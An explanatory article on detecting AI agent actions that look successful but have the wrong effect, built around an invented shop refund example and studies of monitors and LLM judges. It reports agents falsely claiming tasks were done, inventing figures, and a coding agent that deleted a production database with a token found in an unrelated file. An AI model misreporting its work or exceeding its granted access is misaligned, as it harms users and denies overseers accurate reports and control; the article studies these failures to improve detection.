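# Detecting agent actions that look successful but have the wrong effect

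## What is an action that looks successful but is wrong?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses actions and other software carries them out. For example, a customer support agent at an online shop reads a customer's message, looks up the order and issues a refund. It does this through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program read or change something in another. Usually the API's response matches what happened, but sometimes the payment system returns its normal success code when the customer received no refund or was refunded twice, or when the money went to a different customer. These errors are hard to find because error handling usually starts from an error message, and these actions don't produce one.

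### How an agent acts

The language model acts on the payment system only through outside code. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that the model writes a structured request, and that code runs it and returns the result to the conversation. The request is called a tool call, and the code that runs it is called the harness.

Suppose a customer writes that a $25 mug arrived broken. The shop's developers have given the model a list of tools and a description of each tool's inputs. The model writes the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount in a fixed format. The harness extracts those values and sends them to the payment system, which returns a status code and a body. On the web, the status code is a three-digit number, such as 200 for success or 500 for a server error. The body contains the details, such as a refund number.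 The harness adds the response to the conversation, and the model either calls another tool or tells the customer that the money is on its way.

In this arrangement, the model receives only the tool's description and the call's result, not the code that runs in between. If the result is misleading, the model has no other information about what happened unless it makes another call to check.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) represents a tool call as (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r the response, S the state of the outside world before the call and S′ the state after it. A tool is atomic if r ≡ (S → S′), meaning that the response accurately encodes the change. Agent frameworks mostly assume this, but the assumption often fails on real networks and databases. The notation is useful because it separates the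 response from the effect, which is the change the call made in the outside system. It has no symbol for what the user wanted or for what the agent tells people afterwards, and errors also arise at both of those points.

### Four things that can disagree

For the broken mug, the four are:

1. The intention: the customer should get $25 back, once, for that order.
2. The request: the order number and amount that the model put into the tool call.
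3. The effect: what the payment system did with the money.
4. The claim: what the agent then told the customer or the shop.

An agent can send a request that doesn't match what the user intended. For example, a customer wants a refund for order 1182, but the model enters 1128, and the payment system refunds 1128 as requested. The response accurately reports what happened, so checking it alone won't reveal the error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a real case in which a coding agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The agent had created a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request (the proposed change it was supposed to update) tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy.

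An agent's call can run without an error and still use the wrong filter or perform an operation that nobody wanted. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email tasks, Anthropic's model Sonnet made 1,170 calls with four observed API failures, so 99.66% of its calls showed no failure, but its pass rate on the tasks was much lower.

Intentions are also harder to specify than order numbers, and any check against an intention is a check against someone's written version of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a simulated flight booking in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, found a better solution for the user, though an airline might disagree.

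An action can look successful but have a different effect from the one requested. For example, an agent asks for refunds on two items, and the payment system refunds only one but still returns HTTP 200. Mansoor and colleagues list such partial success among their failure modes. Duplicates are slightly different because each call, taken alone, does what the agent asked. If a payment goes through but the reply gets lost, an agent that tries again pays twice.

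Finally, what an agent claims can differ from the actual effect of its action. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), a mail server returns a connection timeout, and the agent tells the user that it has sent the email to all participants. The benchmark's builders planted this false report, so the example does not show how often such errors occur. Anthropic makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end of its transcript (the full record of its messages, tool calls and results) that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

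A silent failure is a tool call that reports success even though its response does not answer the request or it does not have the intended effect. A false success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the system's state shows that it is not. The mail-server case is a false success but not a silent failure, because the error message was visible. The missing second refund is a silent failure, and it also becomes a false success once the agent tells the customer that both refunds are on their way.

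### Wrong reads and wrong writes

A read fetches information and a write changes something. Both can fail silently, and they need different checks.

A read only returns a response, so it is wrong when the response is wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly separates signalled failures, such as a timeout or an HTTP error, from unsignalled ones, where the status looks fine but the content is empty, corrupted or truncated. The content can also look normal. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent one search service four versions of a query that differed only in how the filters were spelled or formatted, or in leaving one out. The service returned 28,417, 0, 160,884 and 160,884 results,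 all with HTTP 200.

The response to a write only reports the change that the call was supposed to make. It can be well formed and include a refund number even if no refund was made. Testing the response can therefore show, in principle, whether a read worked, but verifying a write requires checking the system it was supposed to change. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* lists such a check for writes (a later read must return what the agent wrote) but does not test it.

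A wrong read can lead to a wrong write. For example, an agent might read the wrong price and then refund that amount, with every call succeeding. The damage generally becomes hard to undo at the write. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts financial transactions, deletions and sent messages among irreversible actions. A wrong read that the agent never acts on may do no harm.

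### The refund example

We will use an invented example to compare the methods. A shop's support agent issues 2,000 refunds a day. The refunds average $40, with a large standard deviation of $60 because most are small and a few are for hundreds of dollars. Ten refunds a day are wrong, but every call returns HTTP 200.

That makes $80,000 a day in refunds and an error rate of 0.5%. The ten wrong refunds may include one paid twice, one on the wrong order and one that never reached the customer. If they are of average size, they total about $400 a day, or $146,000 a year. A chart of failed API calls would still show zero, because every call succeeded.

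### Two older ideas

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) describe this problem in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, using the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may return bad data, software on either machine may garble the data while copying it, the network may lose a packet or deliver it twice, and either machine may crash halfway. They propose adding a check at the end, so that each step only has to be reasonably reliable. The program at B reads the finished copy back from disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents, which will almost certainly differ if the contents do) and sends it to A for comparison with the original's checksum. The transfer counts as done only if the two checksums match.

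A perfectly reliable network would remove only one threat from that list, so the final check would still be necessary. The end-to-end argument is that only a check at the endpoints, made with knowledge of what the application needed, can establish that a task was completed correctly. Reliability at lower levels still helps because it makes retries rarer.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that verified a checksum on each hop between gateways (the machines that join local networks). Programmers took this to mean that their data was safe, but the checksums didn't cover data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes there about once in every million. Parts of an operating system's source code passed through it repeatedly, and the owners of the corrupted files had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

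The paper's discussion of acknowledgements offers an even closer parallel to HTTP 200. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a packet to the sender for every message it delivered. This was never very helpful to applications because it didn't show whether the machine at the other end had acted on the message. Only the target application could confirm that. Similarly, a success code from a payment system may mean that it has moved the money or only that it has accepted the request, depending on how the vendor built the API.

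*RUIBench* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that control robots. Over 30 tasks with a single random seed, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended in a claim of completion. Telling the agent which individual actions had failed lowered the share of failed episodes with such a claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries brought it to 75.0% and did not raise the success rate. Controlling a robot arm is very different from issuing refunds, so the percentages should not be applied to refunds, but the tasks can fail for the same reason, which is that each action can work without the task succeeding.

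The argument also applies to agents, but with two difficulties. Saltzer and colleagues call it a guideline that requires care in identifying the endpoints, and a refund's endpoint could be either the payment system's ledger or the customer's card statement. Reading the ledger would catch a refund that never happened but could miss one that got lost on the way to the bank. The second difficulty seems worse. A copied file can be checked against the original with a checksum, but a refund can only be checked against the customer's message and the shop's policy, which a checksum can't do. An endpoint check can therefore compare the effect with the request mechanically, but comparing either one with the intention takes judgement.

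The other idea comes from cloud computing. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to describe failures in which users have problems while the failure detector reports that the system is healthy. The paper calls the underlying feature differential observability, meaning that two observers of the same system see different things. In its simplest example, the part of a program that handles requests is stuck, but the part that sends a regular "heartbeat" signal still runs. The detector checks for heartbeats, so it registers the system as healthy and nothing triggers a repair.

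In one of the Azure cases, virtual machines lost their network connections, for instance through a driver bug. The manager monitoring them still received their heartbeats, which travelled by a local route instead of the broken network. Recovery began only when a user complained.

Huang and colleagues classify cases by whether the application (which may be a person) and the system's own observer detect a problem. If both do, the problem gets fixed. If only the observer does, it can act before anyone is harmed. If only the application does, the case is a gray failure. The refund agent is an example when a customer notices that a refund never arrived but a monitor that counts HTTP errors detects nothing. Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) extends the idea to agents, whose fluent text can turn an internal error into a convincing false report.

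Huang and colleagues classify the remaining case, in which neither side observes a problem, as no failure. But a customer who receives $50 instead of $25 may well say nothing, and then the shop has lost money in a case they count as healthy. Gray failures also tend to worsen until the system goes down and even a poor detector registers it, whereas ten wrong refunds a day can stay at ten indefinitely. Waiting for complaints is therefore a weaker fallback for the shop than it was for Azure.

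### Monitoring, auditing and how to score them

The shop can look for its ten wrong refunds by monitoring individual actions, which means checking each call, its response and the change it made. It can also audit aggregate outcome metrics, which are totals, averages and rates over many actions, such as dollars refunded per day or complaints per thousand orders.

Other authors define monitoring differently. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, counts any type of measurement after deployment as monitoring, which would include both approaches, and describes the field's common terminology as nascent. Partnership on AI uses a narrower term, "real-time failure detection", for automated systems that track an agent as it acts, flag anomalies, and halt it or call in a person. Monitoring, as used in the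 comparison, includes those systems and also a reviewer who reads yesterday's transcripts one by one.

A monitor can identify which refund went wrong, but only if somebody thought of a check that the refund would fail. An aggregate metric can also reveal errors nobody anticipated, if they move the number enough, but it doesn't show which refund was wrong.

Three measures make the methods comparable. Recall is the share of real failures that a method flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions that the method flags. Detection delay is the time or number of actions between the first failure and the first alarm.

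Suppose that a check on the shop's refunds catches eight of the day's ten wrong ones and wrongly flags 1% of the 1,990 correct ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 1%, but about 20 of the roughly 28 alarms staff receive each day are false. When failures are this rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run large services, instead reports precision, the share of detections that were significant, which would be about 29% for the shop's check. A study that gives only the false-alarm rate or only the precision leaves out information the shop needs.

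Suppose the errors begin at 9 a.m. and the first alarm comes at midnight. The delay is then 15 hours, or 1,250 actions if refunds are spread evenly over the day, and about six of those actions are wrong.

An alarm on a daily total flags a day rather than a single refund, so aggregate metrics like this have to be scored by day. Recall is then the share of bad days that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal days that do. This recall isn't directly comparable to the recall of a per-refund check, even when both are 80%.

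Improving one of these measures can also worsen another. Google gives the example of a service with a target of 99.9% success over 30 days. An alert that fires whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1% detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but it could fire 144 times a day while the service still meets its target. Requiring the error rate to stay that high for an hour removes many of the needless alerts, but it also delays the alert for a total outage by an hour. If the shop counted errors by status code, neither rule would help, because its error rate would be zero.

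## How can a call report success and still go wrong?

A wrong refund can come back with HTTP 200 for several reasons:

- The server ignores or misreads part of the request.
- The server accepts the work but never does it.
- The server does the work but its reply gets lost, so the agent tries again and the work happens twice.
- The server works from old data or finishes only part of the job.
- The server does exactly what the agent asked, but to the wrong object or against the shop's rules.

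Why a call went wrong matters because a check that finds one of these errors can miss another. Reading the payment system's ledger, for example, catches a missing refund but not a refund issued for the wrong order. The best measurements are of ignored and misread requests, which researchers can trigger with harmless searches. Evidence on the other mechanisms comes mostly from simulations and single incidents.

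### The server ignores or misreads part of the request

Ye and Dang got those very different counts for nearly the same query from a commercial people search service. The query asked for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The vendor calls that rank "vp" and writes ranges with a comma.

| Seniority | Employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
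| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

The service doesn't recognise "vice_president", so it found nobody, and an agent could conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The API's schema (the machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts) allowed that spelling because it only required text. The hyphen instead made the service ignore the size limit and return as many results as it did without one, so about 82% of them were for companies of the wrong size. A careful reader might be suspicious of an empty result, but probably not of 160,884 plausible records.

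Since no single response reveals the problem, Ye and Dang compare three calls, a method they call a differential probe:

- Call C leaves out the parameter under test.
- Call A adds a valid value for that parameter.
- Call B adds an altered value instead.

The test compares three calls: A uses the original value, B uses an altered value, and C omits the parameter. Each response gets a signature that combines the number of results with a fingerprint of the first five rows. If the server rejects B, the call fails with an explicit error. If B's signature matches A's, the server interpreted the altered value correctly. If B returns no results but A does, the call failed silently, as with "vice_president". If B's signature matches C's, the server dropped the parameter, as with "51-200". Any other result means that the server turned the value into something else.

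The comparison comes from older work on testing web APIs, and Ye and Dang don't claim it as their own. They contribute a method that generates the altered values automatically and makes them resemble a language model's likely mistakes, such as a synonym, a capital letter or a misspelled parameter name.

Results from a live service can change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042, so the probe sends C twice and allows for some drift. The probe also can't test a parameter when A and C match, because dropping that parameter would make no visible difference. Ye and Dang excluded 42 of 135 parameters for this reason, and 22 more because the server rejected a value they had expected to be valid. Some of the 42 may be parameters that the server always ignores. If so, the problem is more common than the study reports.

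That left 71 parameters and 219 altered calls to 27 vendors. In 111 of the calls, the altered value broke a rule that the schema stated in a form software can check, such as a list of allowed values. All 111 returned an error. In another 61 calls, the rule appeared only in a sentence written for human readers, and 44 of those failed silently. In the remaining 47 calls, the servers interpreted the altered value correctly.

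Ye and Dang made all 111 calls through Monid, a company that sells access to many vendors' APIs through one account and checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Monid's checker produced 110 of the 111 errors, so those requests never reached the vendors. Ye and Dang argue that this explains their result rather than undermining it, because a checker can only enforce rules it can read and passes everything else to the vendor. That seems right, but it doesn't show how the vendors' own servers would have handled the same bad values. A shop that calls its payment provider directly may have no checker in between.

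Monid's checking was also uneven. When Ye and Dang sent five services a parameter that the schema didn't mention, one rejected it and four returned normal results. But the checker's error messages were much more useful than the vendors'. All 113 of its rejections named the faulty parameter and listed the allowed values, which is enough for an agent to correct the call, while the 14 vendor rejections all read "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

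The paper discloses a conflict of interest, as Ye, Dang and their co-authors, Zongrong Li and Feiyou Guo, all list Monid as an affiliation. They sampled only services on Monid that read data, cost at most two cents a call and accepted a valid call that the researchers could construct, so the sample contains no refunds or other writes. A table in the appendix also adds up to 254 outcomes from 22 vendors, not 219 from 27. It shows the same pattern, but three vendors account for 35 of its 64 silent failures, so 44 out of 61 isn't a rate for APIs in general. Silent failures also occur outside Monid. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* found a silent fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs.

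Ye and Dang audited 2,501 public API descriptions, without making any calls, to learn how often schemas leave rules out. Of the 721,320 parameters, 7.5% declared an enumeration (a list of allowed values), and 15.2% declared any rule that software could check. Many of the others don't need such a rule, since a customer's name or the text of a message has no list of allowed values. More worrying, 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose that the schema left out.

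A vocabulary that appeared only in prose was rarer, affecting 0.3% of the public parameters and 2.4% of those on Monid. Ye and Dang suggest that software often generates public schemas from source code, where the list of values already exists, while people write the descriptions for agents by hand. If so, APIs made for agents may have this problem more often than ordinary ones.

### What agents do with an empty result

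Ye and Dang then gave twelve language models ordinary requests, such as finding human resources staff at US companies, and ran the models' calls against live services. The description of the department parameter gave only one example, "executive". The models had to guess the other terms, and in all 88 attempts they chose one that the vendor didn't use. The vendor accepts "hr" and "it" but returns nothing for "human_resources" or "engineering". The descriptions of two other parameters listed every accepted term, and only 9 of 178 attempts on those parameters failed.

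The researchers next turned the department vocabulary into an enumeration and changed nothing else. Failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The enumeration both showed the models the accepted terms and allowed software to reject any others. Judging by the 9 failures in 178, listing the terms in the description would probably have solved most of the problem too. The vendor hadn't published the full list either, so Ye and Dang had to find the terms by trial and error.

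The failure also depends on how easily models can guess the right terms. The 355 calls to two other vendors produced no wrongly empty results. One of those vendors documented no values for its language parameter, but the models all used standard codes such as "en" and "fr", which worked.

An empty result may do no harm if the agent treats it with suspicion. To test this, Ye and Dang let the models read the response, try again and answer the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The model tried again in 11 of those (12%), which the paper counts as detecting the failure, but none of the 11 recovered. Models looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the vendor's term was "it". One model looking for engineers dropped the department filter, received 42,619,384 unfiltered results and went back to guessing.

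In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that there were no such people, though the true numbers were in the millions. In 12%, it made up a figure, such as 120,000 people in human resources at US companies. Most answers included some hedge, but 28% were denials without one. A separate language model sorted the answers into these categories.

Counting only retries as detection seems too strict. One hedged answer suggested that the department value might need to be different, so that model had more or less found the problem but left the user to fix it. The 12% detection rate therefore probably understates how often models noticed something odd, but the strict definition doesn't affect the 0% repair rate.

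Suppose the shop's agent checks for an earlier refund by searching for order 1182 with the status "refunded", but the payment system labels completed refunds "settled". The search returns nothing, so the agent refunds the order again.

### The server accepts the work but never does it

Some jobs take too long for the caller to wait, so the server queues them and replies at once. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding and colleagues, 2022), the current HTTP specification, defines the status code 202 Accepted for this. The reference page *HTTP status code 202 Accepted* gives sending an email and generating a report as typical uses.

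According to *2××*, another reference page, a request that receives a 202 Accepted response "might or might not eventually be acted upon". HTTP also has no way to send a second status code once the job has succeeded or failed. The response should tell the caller where to follow the job's progress, but the caller still has to check.

Suppose the shop's payment system puts a refund in a queue and returns 202. The harness treats every code from 200 to 299 as success, so the model tells the customer that the money is on its way, and the conversation ends. That night, the program that processes the queue crashes, or the bank rejects the refund. Any error message goes to the payment company's logs and never reaches the agent. If the API returns 200 for queued work, the agent can't even tell from the status code that the refund is still pending.

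People can also make the opposite mistake of thinking a slow action has failed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, an August 2026 post on the hosting company Railway's support forum, meirelon described trying to delete a storage volume. The API returned "true", but the volume was still there. After five attempts by different routes, meirelon reported that the calls had no effect. But the deletion was already queued, because Railway keeps volumes that hold data for 48 hours before removing them. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) reported the same problem and got the same explanation.

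A pending refund looks the same as one that will never arrive, so anyone who checks has to know how long the job should take. Railway's success message didn't mention the 48 hours, as meirelon pointed out.

### The reply gets lost and the agent pays twice

If the reply to a refund request is lost, the call times out even though the refund went through. When the agent sends the refund again, the payment system can treat it as a new request, pay a second time and return HTTP 200. The log then shows an error followed by a success, which looks like a brief network problem that a retry solved.

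Mansoor and colleagues consider this among the hardest cases to handle because the agent has no reliable sign of whether the first call worked. Some existing methods have agents reflect on a failure and try something else, which helps if the agent chose the wrong tool or entered the wrong amount. Here the first attempt was correct, so another attempt only adds a second payment. Mansoor and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated environment with planted faults, so the results show how duplicates arise but not how often they happen in real shops.

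Repeating some requests is harmless. *Idempotent*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers, calls an operation idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. Deleting a file is idempotent because the file is already gone after the first request, but paying $25 is not. HTTP methods tell the server what kind of operation to perform. PUT and DELETE are idempotent by definition, but POST, which APIs often use to create a payment or an order, is not guaranteed to be.

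Under RFC 9110, which ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?* summarises, client software should not automatically repeat a request that isn't idempotent unless repeating it is known to be safe or the client can detect that the original never took effect. This rule is hard to apply when a language model repeats a tool call on its own, because the tool description it receives may not mention the HTTP method or whether repeating the call is safe. A common remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the server can recognise a repeat.

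### Old data and unfinished work

Many online databases keep several copies of the same data, and a change takes time to reach all of them, so a read straight after a write may return the old value. Such a system is called eventually consistent if all the copies end up with the latest value once changes stop.

Mansoor and colleagues point out that reading out-of-date data can make a careful agent repeat an action. The agent issues a refund, then looks it up to check. The lookup goes to a copy of the data that hasn't received the change yet, so the agent finds no refund and issues another, even though the first had gone through as the original response reported.

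Data can also go out of date between two calls. Suppose the agent reads order 1182 at 10:01 and finds no refund. A staff member refunds it by phone at 10:02, and the agent tries to refund it at 10:03. If the payment system compares versions of the order, it rejects the agent's request with an error because the order has changed. Mansoor and colleagues call this a stale conflict. If the system doesn't compare versions, both refunds may go through.

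Unfinished work can look like success because part of the result is there. In one of Mansoor and colleagues' simulated tasks, the agent has to record an invoice, and a planted fault can leave a row in the database without all the required fields. A check for the row alone would pass. They therefore count the task as successful only if the row exists and its invoice number and amount match what the agent sent. Someone has to write such a condition for each kind of action, because the API call alone doesn't specify what should be true afterwards.

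Reads can also be incomplete. When *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* tested requests for more records than a page could hold, 6 of 14 APIs returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. If the shop's agent asked for all 2,000 of the day's refunds and received only 100, it might report a total of about $4,000 instead of $80,000.

### The call is valid but the action is wrong

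A call can succeed and still go wrong because the agent asked for the wrong thing. Ye and Dang found a mild case in a car search whose description listed the possible conditions as "used or new". When users wanted certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible results. The service also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned, but the description left it out. Ye and Dang call this a semantic downgrade, meaning the model weakens the request to fit the terms it has. Their three-call probe can't detect the error because the results match the request, so finding it requires knowing what the user wanted.

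A much more serious case happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using.

The most detailed account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found login details that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and searched for an access token. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token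 to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data.

The agent then sent one volumeDelete request with the volume's ID. Railway's API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. According to Crane, the deletion also removed the backups in the same volume, and the newest backup he could recover was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them.

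Crane wrote the post while the data were still missing and he was angry with both suppliers. Later accounts support his main facts but report a better outcome. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent used a valid token and that the API deleted the volume immediately, whereas the same deletion through Railway's website would have waited 48 hours. He also writes that Railway recovered the database and that the backups had only looked unavailable.

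The ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) is more independent. Crane, in an interview, and Railway's chief executive, in a statement, both said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the chief executive getting involved. The report mistakenly describes Cursor as Railway's product, but Crane and Railway had little reason to agree on the recovery unless it happened.

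Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one kind of operation. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, such as ones limited to a single project, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. These claims are partly compatible, since a token limited to one project might still be able to delete that project's data.

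The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. But a language model can write a plausible explanation after the fact even if it doesn't describe what led to the action. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent considered the deletion a reasonable step, but Railway's records would presumably contain only the request.

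The API worked as documented. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee quoted the documentation's warning that volumeDelete permanently removes the volume and all its data. Comparing the effect with the request at PocketOS would therefore have shown no error, because the call requested the volume's deletion and the volume was gone.

Crane writes that both Cursor's instructions and his project's rules warned the agent against destructive actions the user hadn't asked for. But these rules were only text for the model to follow, much like the prose-only rules in Ye and Dang's study, and no software enforced them when the deletion request arrived.

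Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would also be reversible for 48 hours, and gave the incident as the reason. This is the delay that confused meirelon in August. It makes a mistaken deletion much less harmful, but makes it harder to confirm that an intended deletion has worked.

Crane noticed the damage quickly and, by his account, had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A bad refund is much harder to notice. Suppose the shop gives refunds only within 30 days, and the agent refunds a mug bought a year ago. Unless the software enforces the 30-day limit, the payment system pays the $25 and returns HTTP 200.

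## Can the agent or a model reading its transcript tell?

The cheapest way for the shop to monitor refunds is to believe the agent when it says the money is on its way. For a little more money, the shop can add a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent did its job. Neither option needs access to the payment system.

The agent, or a model reading its transcript, can fail to notice a wrong effect because the transcript contains no evidence of it, or because the model misses or misreads the evidence that is there. A better model or prompt may help with the second problem, but it can't supply missing evidence.

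### What a transcript can leave out

Suppose two customers report broken mugs. The agent requests both refunds in the same way and receives HTTP 200 each time, but one refund arrives and the other gets stuck in a queue. The agent responded sensibly to what it received in both cases, and the transcripts differ only in names and numbers, so a judge reading them has no more reason to flag the stuck refund than the one that arrived.

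Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this idea on a simulated support desk. A script handles each case correctly, then a program changes one step and replays the run, so most faulty runs have a correct twin to compare with. The measure is paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct twins flagged

If a fault doesn't change the text the judge reads, the judge's expected Δ is zero, however capable the judge is.

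Four of the six fault types, including a refund issued without the required eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply could not distinguish these faults from their correct twins. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type, but flagged the twins just as often, so Δ was zero. When the same model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

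The full transcript helped because a skipped eligibility check shows up as a missing call, but no call is missing when a refund is stuck in a queue. The sample of 100 correct runs is also small, and Mohammadi's confidence interval includes false-alarm rates of up to 3.6%. At that rate, the shop would get about 72 false alarms a day, compared with ten wrong refunds.

The judge did much worse on a fault that was plainly visible. In 50 runs, the script followed the procedure but added an invented promise to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order" when no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge that checked every step caught nine of the 50, and eight of those nine replies contained the same sentence about a voucher. In 11 of the 41 misses, it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. The judge had all the information it needed, so the misses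 were due to poor judgement.

Mohammadi also let Qwen 2.5 run the support desk for 60 cases. A rule-based checker found 13 failures, and the judge caught six of them. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped there, and written an answer that sounded as if the problem had been resolved. In the same round of tests, the judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases of stopping early, so planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. However, the sample is small, and the same model acted as agent and judge.

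### How often agents claim success falsely

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success in two public collections of agent runs. Both collections include automatic checks of the final database, so an agent can't pass by sounding confident.

The first collection comes from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. The agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check whether the apps' data changed as the task required. A run counts as a false success if the agent wrote "success" but the tests failed. Of 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, 1,425 (75.8%) were false successes.

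This percentage leaves out two of the four AppWorld agent designs, which Advani excluded because they wrote "success" whenever they finished. It also leaves out 1,042 runs in which the other two designs stopped without writing a status. If all of those runs were failures, including them would lower the percentage to about 49%. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

The shop would care more about what share of success claims are false. In Advani's counts, the agents in the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their claims were false. AppWorld's tasks are hard for these models, so an agent that handles simple refunds should do much better.

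The other collection, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A run fails if the final database doesn't match the required state. Advani searched the closing messages of failed runs for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". This method agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 sampled failures.

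Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (36%) were false successes, or about 6% of all 9,876 runs. False successes made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the retailer but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani suggests that such a check may discourage false claims. That's plausible, but only one company had this check, so other differences between the tasks could explain the lower share.

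### Why the judges did badly

Advani gave five judge models a sample of tau2-bench transcripts and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

The highest score any judge reached was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 when it read the whole transcript. Judges tended to take confident closing language as a sign that the work was done.

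Missing information seems to be only part of the explanation. The study's best evidence of poor judgement comes from the three judges that Advani gave the task's full specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. They could in principle have compared those actions with the calls in the transcript, but Sonnet still scored only 0.63.

The AppWorld experiment is harder to interpret because the judges saw only the names of the calls, not the values sent or the responses. Advani concludes that they took long, complex sequences of calls as evidence of completed work, even when none of the calls changed anything. A judge that sees 50 call names and no results could easily make this mistake, since it has little evidence besides the apparent effort.

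But the sample contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no real successes, so the right answer to "Did the agent complete its task?" was always no. A perfect judge that answered no each time with equal confidence would score 0.5, so the best judge's 0.54 doesn't show that it was bad at recognising failure.

### What the simple classifiers read

Advani also trained simple text classifiers. They count words and pairs of neighbouring words, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. On tau2-bench tasks held out of training, the AUROC was about 0.83. Influential phrases included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of", though the classifier doesn't check whether a refund exists.

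The labels may have made this task easier. Advani used success phrases to label false successes, so every false success contained one, while a real success didn't need to. Removing the 30 most influential words and phrases barely changed the score, which is some evidence against this. However, that test used a random split in which the same tasks could appear in training and testing, so the classifier may have learned which tasks usually fail.

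On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 using call names. Repeated reads of payment records, for example, pointed to false success. But this test again compared false successes with honest failures, which the agent's own report of "success" or "fail" already separates. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifier can tell true claims of success from false ones.

Classifiers transferred poorly between businesses, scoring at most about 0.69 when trained on the airline and tested on the retailer, or the reverse. Adding 100 examples each of false success and honest failure from the new business raised the score to 0.83 for the better type of classifier. At ten wrong refunds a day, the shop would need at least ten days to collect 100 of them, and it would need another way to find them.

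Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. These figures aren't comparable because the two methods were tested on runs with different proportions of false successes. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's, so flagging 10% of the judge's runs could find at most about 21% of them. The AUROC gap doesn't depend on these proportions, so the classifier still looks better, but by much less than the reported percentages suggest.

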